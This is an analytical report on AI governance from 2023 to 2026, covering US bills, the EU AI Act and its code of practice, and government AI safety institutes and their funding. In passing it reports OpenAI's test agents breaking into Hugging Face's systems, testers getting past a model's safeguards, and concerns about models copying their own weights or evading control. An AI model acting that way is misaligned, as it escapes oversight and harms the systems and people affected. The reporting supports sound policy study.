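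In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a broad draft in June 2026, known as the Great American AI Act. It combined safety rules for frontier models with a new, narrower limit on state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that the limit would apply to laws on how companies develop models before deployment and would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not affect laws on chatbots already in use. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

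On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would go further towards the 2023 request for auditing than anything Congress considered during the window.

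*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access for development or evaluation. Any duty that starts at deployment would therefore not cover a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI was testing its agents, not selling them, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking new language on containing models and a committee session on the bill in September.

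On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to put the federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into statute, but the bill has not become law. It would change the centre's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year, which Obernolte, its sponsor, called "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

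In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess lasting until early November so members could pass AI safeguards first, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks, and a House Democrat circulated a draft on liability the same day, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. Any of these bills not passed by early January will expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

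## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

Unlike Congress, the European Union (EU) passed a law that binds the developers of frontier models. It adopted this law, the AI Act, in 2024, within the two-year window. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these developers since August 2026.

The European Commission presented its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*), almost two years before the pause letter. That draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during 2022 and 2023, so the warnings could have influenced only some of the drafting.

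### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the member governments, then each adopt their own version and negotiate a common text.

The 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants, and required some other systems to disclose that they were AI. A large language model has no single use, so it was unclear which rules would apply to it. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the proposal "a poor fit" for foundation models, which are large models that companies build other products on and that can develop abilities their makers did not plan.

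Member governments were working on this gap well before ChatGPT existed. On 17 May 2022 they discussed a French text defining general-purpose AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under that position, some of the high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems that could end up inside a high-risk product. But the Commission would first have to consult, assess the impact and write a further rule on how to apply them, according to the Council of the EU's *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

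Parliament wanted much more. It adopted its version by a large majority on 14 June 2023, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). The vote came two weeks after the extinction statement, but a negotiating text from April, the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), already mentioned foundation models. The extinction statement therefore cannot be the origin of these rules, though the pause letter came out three weeks before the April text.

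The European Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many different tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. Parliament's amendments, in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), would have required developers of foundation models of any size to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. These developers would also have had to test and document each model and register it in an EU database.

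| Text | What it required of developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nothing specific to them |
| Council position, December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements, after a further rule from the Commission |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Risk reduction, testing, documentation and registration for all foundation models |
| Agreement between them, December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most capable |

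### The attempt to substitute self-regulation

By autumn 2023, negotiators were moving towards stricter duties for more capable models. But in November, two months after von der Leyen had quoted the extinction statement to Parliament, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from their domestic AI companies. The best known were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which both developed such models. Officials from Parliament walked out of talks over the change, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023).

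In a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments still supported "a comprehensive regulation of AI systems", but argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. For the models, they wanted a code of conduct under which each developer would publish a data sheet with technical information, the intended uses and the results of studies on bias. There would be no penalties at first, and later only for repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), carrying a Reuters report, described the commitments as "voluntary, but binding", which leaves it unclear what would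 happen to a company that refused.

The three governments also argued on commercial grounds against binding only the largest developers, most of which were American. Although an exemption appeared to favor smaller European companies, customers might trust those companies less and buy elsewhere. The governments therefore wanted one code for all developers.

The argument about uses has some force, since the same model can draft a school essay or a fraudulent email. But a business that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot examine how the developer trained it, and cannot remove a dangerous ability it doesn't know about. Regulating only the uses would have put much of the burden on the companies least able to make the model safer. AI experts warned the German government in a public letter on 28 November that the Act would be a historic failure if it left out foundation models.

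On the same day, Spain, which then chaired the Council's meetings, sent member governments a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It described its own provisions as "very limited obligations". It kept a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk", which would cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers could show compliance by following a code of practice.

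Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. They kept the stricter tier and the code of practice but lowered the compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train GPT-4, which is above the final threshold but below the one in the Spanish draft.

France, Germany and Italy could probably have stopped the law. Opponents can block a law of this kind in the Council if they include at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. The three have about 47%, so they needed only one more country. But Parliament would not accept a law without binding duties for these models, and a European election was due in June 2024. Holding out meant risking the whole Act, most of which the three governments supported. They had also won substantial concessions. Most European models fell below the threshold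 for the stricter tier, developers of open-source models got exemptions, and an industry code became the main way to comply. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

### How the final rules work

The law takes a developer through five steps.

1. The developer works out whether it has a general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. The Commission's guidelines use a rough test: more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of training compute, and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video.
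2. If so, it must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.
3. The law presumes systemic risk if the total training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its panel of scientists.
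4. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.
5. If a developer breaks these rules, the Commission can order it to fix the problem, restrict the model or take it off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher of the two for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

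"Systemic risk" includes major harm to public health, security or society that could spread at scale. The Act's preamble mentions models that help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems controlling models that do not follow human intent. These are close to the dangers that Amodei and Russell described to the Senate in July 2023.

The European threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. Running at 40% of its theoretical speed, a computing cluster just large enough to fall under that order's reporting rules would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 29. The lower threshold makes the European rules less vulnerable to the problem that Kaplan's disclosure raised, because a Claude model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations could still exceed it. The Commission can also designate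 models below the threshold and change the threshold itself, so a more efficient training method would not automatically put a developer outside the rules.

Even so, the rules only partly meet some of the 2023 requests. They earn 1 point for licensing because a developer has to notify the Commission but does not need its permission, which makes this registration. The Commission can withdraw a model, which is close to revoking a licence, but only after finding a problem. The rules also earn 1 for tracking, because the Act covers models and not computing clusters, and 1 for auditing, because the developer tests its own model and no independent auditor has to certify it. These scores are the same for May 2025, when the EU had adopted the duties, and December 2026, when they apply.

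The law also has a gap, because its definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer may therefore have fewer duties for a model in its laboratory than for a much weaker one on the market, at least until it decides to release the stronger model.

### Adoption and application

Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May, the same day companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, starting the timetable for its rules, but model developers had no duties under it yet.

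| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were already on the market before August 2025 |

Europe had a law regulating frontier models in 2024, but its duties did not yet apply to developers. In May 2025 a developer could still release such a model in Europe without telling the Commission. Enforcement was delayed until a year after the duties began, so a developer who ignored the rules in that year broke the law but faced no fine for it.

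### The code of practice

The Act describes developers' duties only briefly. For instance, it requires them to evaluate their models with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but does not list any tests. A code of practice gives the details. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 warnings, was one of the chairs. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline for it and about three weeks before the duties started.

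Two chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every developer of such models must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company has to decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept. It must give the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, a report on each new model by the time the model is released. It also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already judged safe, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

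The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. A company must report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days if there has been a serious security breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), and ten days if someone has died.

Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, which were promises the public had no power to enforce. Companies still set their own risk thresholds under the code, but they now have to justify those thresholds to an official who can ask for more, which is a real improvement.

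About two dozen companies signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law, so Meta has the same duties and must explain to the AI Office how it meets them. Signing also gives a company only limited protection. Only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a developer has complied, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

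The code therefore gave France, Germany and Italy part of what they had asked for in 2023, since companies helped shape the rules and can choose whether to sign. The main difference from what they had asked for is that a company can now be fined if it ignores both the code and the duties behind it.

### Marking AI-generated content

The EU has gone furthest in meeting the pause letter's request for watermarking. Under Article 50 of the Act, providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Chatbot providers must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial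 responsibility for it.

The Commission's 2021 proposal already included the rules on chatbots and deepfakes. The duty to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content was added later. The Spanish draft placed that duty on model developers, while the final law places it on providers of finished systems. The Future of Life Institute had wanted the mark in the model itself.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that summer gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Breaking it can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The first signatories of a separate code on marking AI content included more than 180 organisations, according to the same report. OpenAI, one of them, attaches signed records to files and also embeds a watermark in the content.

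The EU earns 1 point for provenance in May 2025 and 2 in December 2026, when an enforceable duty to mark synthetic content is in force. The score reflects the duty, and how well the marks work is not yet known. Someone can strip the attached records from a file, and a short text has little room for a hidden pattern. A mark that only software can read is also little help to someone who sees a fake photograph on a platform that does not check for the mark.

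### Liability

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two liability laws. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did. Victims would still have had to show fault, so the proposal fell short of the strict liability that the Future of Life Institute wanted. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October.

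The other law, a revised Product Liability Directive, survived, and the EU adopted it in October 2024. It makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. Someone injured by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If a model is a component of another company's product, both companies can be liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. The institute had asked for this kind of shared responsibility.

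The directive still has large exceptions. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination, damage to reputation or purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim. In most cases a maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, because developers often cannot predict what their models will do.

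The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so nobody could use it yet at the start of that month. It gets 1 point at both dates because it covers only some harms.

### What the digital omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council signed the part on AI on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before much of the Act was due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

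The main change was a delay for high-risk uses. Rules for systems that help decide on jobs, school places or loans now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The official reason is that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

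The omnibus left the duties on frontier models in place. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the following changes that affect their developers:

- The Commission still assesses whether a code of practice is adequate, but can no longer turn the code on models into a general rule for everyone.
- The AI Office supervises products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and can inspect the company's premises in such cases.
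- For those products, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company defies it.
- From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against it.

The EU therefore postponed protections against harms that critics of the 2023 warnings had called more urgent, such as discrimination in hiring, while its rules on systemic risk went ahead on time. This difference seems to have resulted more from missing standards and complaints from many industries than from a judgement about which danger was greater. The rules for frontier models affect only a few companies, and a code of practice for them was ready.

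Some critics think the omnibus changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU merely gave itself more time.

### Enforcement so far

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to examine models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is enough to question a few developers but not to repeat all their tests.

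The new powers took effect just after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to be more active. The reporting duty is meant to bring such incidents to officials' attention.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of these developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected companies to have finished their documentation, checked whether their models posed systemic risk, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions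 about their evaluation, incident and security duties. It also opened channels for whistleblowers, members of the public and businesses that build on the models.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. American officials had collected answers to similar questions in 2024, but companies were no longer required to provide them after Trump revoked Biden's order, whereas the EU would have to pass a new law to remove its requirement.

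By early December 2026, four months after its powers began, the Commission had not announced any fines or orders to withdraw a frontier model. This is not surprising, since an investigation has to give the company a chance to respond. The AI Office still earns the full 2 points as a dedicated regulator because it has staff and has begun using its power to demand information. It earned 1 point in May 2025, when it existed but could not punish anyone.

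Its ability to check the answers is less certain. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. A month later, two members of Parliament, several campaign groups and researchers including Russell signed an open letter to EU leaders. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much compute a company has used and what its own tests found.

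## New government institutes and public money

After the 2023 warnings, governments began setting up AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States launched the first two in the same week of November, around the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institutes gave governments staff who could examine unreleased models themselves. Unlike the EU's AI Office, however, they cannot compel a company to do anything. They see a model before release only if its developer agrees, and the developer decides what to do about the results.

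### How an institute tests a model

The developer usually gives the testers access to an unreleased model over the internet and keeps the model weights to itself. The testers ask the model questions about topics such as growing a dangerous virus, and compare its answers with those of human experts and older models. They give it tools and let it try to break into computers on an isolated network. They also look for ways around the safeguards that are meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Finally, they report to the developer, which can change the model, delay it or release it as it is.

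Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after launch, and gives away much of its testing software. It also studies loss of control, including whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them, and how people could oversee a system that does not reliably do what its makers intended.

The British and American institutes could ask a company to delay a model's release but could not compel it to, even if testing revealed serious dangers. In an early joint test, they examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly known methods. The institutes published this finding on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Anthropic had broken no rule, and other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

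One argument for relying on consent is that a company that trusts the testers may show them things that no law would have listed in advance, while a regulator that can ban a product may get more guarded answers. The British institute credits its close work with companies for "privileged access" to how they develop models. But an institute that depends on goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies, and it can do little if one of them declines to share its most worrying model. In June 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised Britain early or priority access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test models before release.

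### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The British government announced a taskforce on foundation models on 13 March 2023, nine days before the date on the pause letter. On 24 April it promised the taskforce an initial £100 million. Ministers said the money was mainly for building up Britain's own AI capabilities and using them safely in public services.

The taskforce's purpose changed over the summer. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. He had published an essay that April calling for companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. By then its main work was assessing the risks of the most capable models, and Bengio was one of its advisers. Sunak repeated the extinction statement in his October speech at the Royal Society and announced that the taskforce would become a permanent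 institute. The AI Safety Institute opened on 2 November 2023.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team and was also advising the prime minister on AI. An institute that hires from the industry it examines may be slow to criticise former colleagues, but few people outside the leading companies have worked on frontier models.

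### Safety becomes security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start.

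These two statements are roughly right about the most serious risks. More than a year later, the institute still listed research on alignment, control and autonomous AI, so the name change did not end the work on loss of control that the 2023 warnings had called for.

In 2023, critics such as Bender and Gebru argued that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from discrimination and other existing harms. Two years later, a public institute whose founding owed much to that talk said openly that bias was not its concern. But its new work on fraud and abuse images does address existing harms, so the critics were only partly right about this institute.

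In the same announcement, the government publicised an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. The government was therefore testing Anthropic's models while asking the company to help the British economy grow. The two aims do not have to conflict, but the partnership would make a damaging test result more awkward for the government.

### Britain's budget for the institute

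DSIT (2025) published the institute's planned budget, along with those of other research bodies:

| Financial year | Planned budget |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million |

The budget falls by 9% after the first year and then stays flat. Inflation of 2% a year would reduce its real value by about a further 6% by 2029/30. According to the department, the plan is to "maintain current operations", and the figures are a guide and may differ from what each body spends.

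The four years at £60 million add up to £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had already reported that sum in June 2025 as part of a £2 billion plan for AI, so the June announcement and the October table cover the same money. The institute's share of the plan is 12%, about half of the 25% that the Future of Life Institute wanted national AI laboratories to spend on safety. The rest pays for things like support for British AI companies and a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research.

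The government raised the institute's budget in October 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. If the institute received this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise to £100 million.

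The increase was part of a package for AI safety and British technology firms that Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put at more than £700 million, so the institute's share is at most about 17%. Another £165 million is for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million is for two cyber defence projects. This spending could limit the damage if someone misuses AI, but it does not fund research into making AI models themselves safer. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the new laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which gives Britain another reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it tests.

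### No British law on frontier models

The British institute still has no legal power to stop a release or to demand access to a model. In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government said it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by December 2026.

The government's language became more urgent in the autumn of 2026, as the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) shows. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was a request, though it was close to what Marcus proposed to the US Senate in 2023. Narayan also said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". It was then considering changes to a cyber security bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses.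 That bill is meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities, so changing it would not necessarily give the institute any power over developers.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Legal powers would let it test models whose developers refused access, but it might then lose some of the informal cooperation on which it has built its expertise. Britain could avoid this by giving the powers to a separate regulator and keeping the scientists as advisers, though it would need to create that regulator.

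### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute began as part of NIST, the federal standards agency, which does not regulate companies. The Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the president signed his executive order on AI.

Congress did not fund the institute until March 2024, when it provided up to $10 million. Cantwell and senators of both parties welcomed the money in a Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, and Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding* called it a "down payment". The same spending bill cut NIST's overall budget, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill*, so NIST had little to spare for the institute.

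In July 2024 the institute got another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology (MeriTalk). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said in GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) that the money would speed up work on testing. The one-time award temporarily doubled the institute's funding but did not raise its annual budget.

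The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. The agreements set out how it would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

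### Two new names and a move towards the White House

The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025, four days after the two-year period ended. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks".

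The centre's other duties changed more. It became the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research, and took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. An agency that defends an industry abroad has a reason to play down bad news about it at home. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition.

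By November 2026 the centre had become less accountable to the public. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A new director was fired in April after only days in the job. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

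By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials from outside NIST were helping to run it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that, about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration was planning to move three senior centre staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials separately told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

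Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and more influence would help if the testers found something alarming and needed a quick decision. But as long as the centre does not publish its results, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials acted on a warning or suppressed it. The administration has also not said how it will monitor the promises that six companies made in the September accord, though the centre would be an obvious choice for the job.

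The centre's annual allocation is still $10 million, which Schumer called a down payment in 2024. The Associated Press put that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate of $1.34 to the pound, the British budget of £60 million is about $80 million, so the Associated Press's comparison is right even without the October increase. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Congress could also protect the centre by passing a bill to establish it in law. Roll Call followed that bill through a House committee in June.

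### Institutes in other countries

Several other governments set up similar bodies before the window closed:

| Body | Start | Budget | Staff | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Within that of a government IT agency | About 30 in 2025 | Guidance and voluntary tests |
| EU AI Office | February 2024 | Within that of the European Commission | About 140 planned | Since August 2026, can demand information, fine developers and restrict models |
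| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Small office that relies on outside researchers | Research and advice |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Within that of a state research institute | About 30 planned | Research and voluntary tests |
| France's INESIA | January 2025 | No separate budget at its creation | Drawn from four existing bodies | Research and advice |

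Governments created less new capacity than the number of institutes suggests. France linked existing bodies. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to a university research centre it had opened in 2022, before the warnings, with S$50 million. Only the EU's office can punish a developer, and it was designed to enforce the AI Act as well as to study models.

Smaller institutes can test models in languages that American and British researchers do not speak, or check another institute's results. But a team of 30 cannot examine every major model across several kinds of risk, and a developer has less reason to delay a release for a small institute than for one in its main market.

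### Help with lost jobs and political disruption

The pause letter also called for well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause. No government appears to have created such a body within the two-year window.

In the United States, Biden's executive order commissioned two studies, one by the president's economic advisers on AI's effects on the labour market and one by the Department of Labor on how agencies could support workers who lost their jobs to it. Canada came closer to what the letter called for. In April 2024 it promised C$50 million to retrain workers AI might affect, such as those in the creative industries. The same C$2.4 billion package funded its safety institute, but most of the money was for computing power.

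These measures earn 1 point at both dates. The Canadian money earns only 1 because it went to an existing training programme not created for AI, and a promise of retraining money is not evidence that anyone had received training by May 2025. It could arguably earn 2, since it had a budget and dealt directly with jobs.

Britain later did more. In March 2026 the government announced an AI Economics Institute to monitor AI's effects on productivity and jobs, according to AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* adds that it plans to open the institute to cooperation with the other G7 countries. The October 2026 budget included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry and how Britain should prepare. An institute with its own money for this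 subject would earn the full 2 points, but this one came too late to count. Its work is mainly research, so workers who lose their jobs will need help from elsewhere.

### How much public money went to safety research

The table lists the main public commitments to AI safety research made between 22 March 2023 and 30 May 2025. It also gives an estimated annual amount for each, for comparison with private investment in 2025. The conversions use $1.34 to the pound and 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar.

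| Commitment | Total | Stage | Estimate for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, April 2023 | £100 million ($134 million) | Promised | None, as the institute's own budget covers 2025 |
| British institute, 2025/26 | £66 million ($89 million) | Budgeted | $89 million |
| Safeguarded AI, Britain | £59 million ($79 million) | Budgeted | $20 million, if spread over four years |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million ($36 million) | Budgeted | $7 million |
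| American institute, 2024 | Up to $10 million | Budgeted | $10 million |
| Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million | Awarded | None, as it was a single award in 2024 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $6 million | Awarded | $6 million |
| **Total** | **$364 million** | | **$132 million** |

Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds high-risk research. It aims to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a given setting. The Carnegie Mellon money is a NIST grant for an AI research centre. The table includes the full grant, although some of the centre's work may have little to do with safety.

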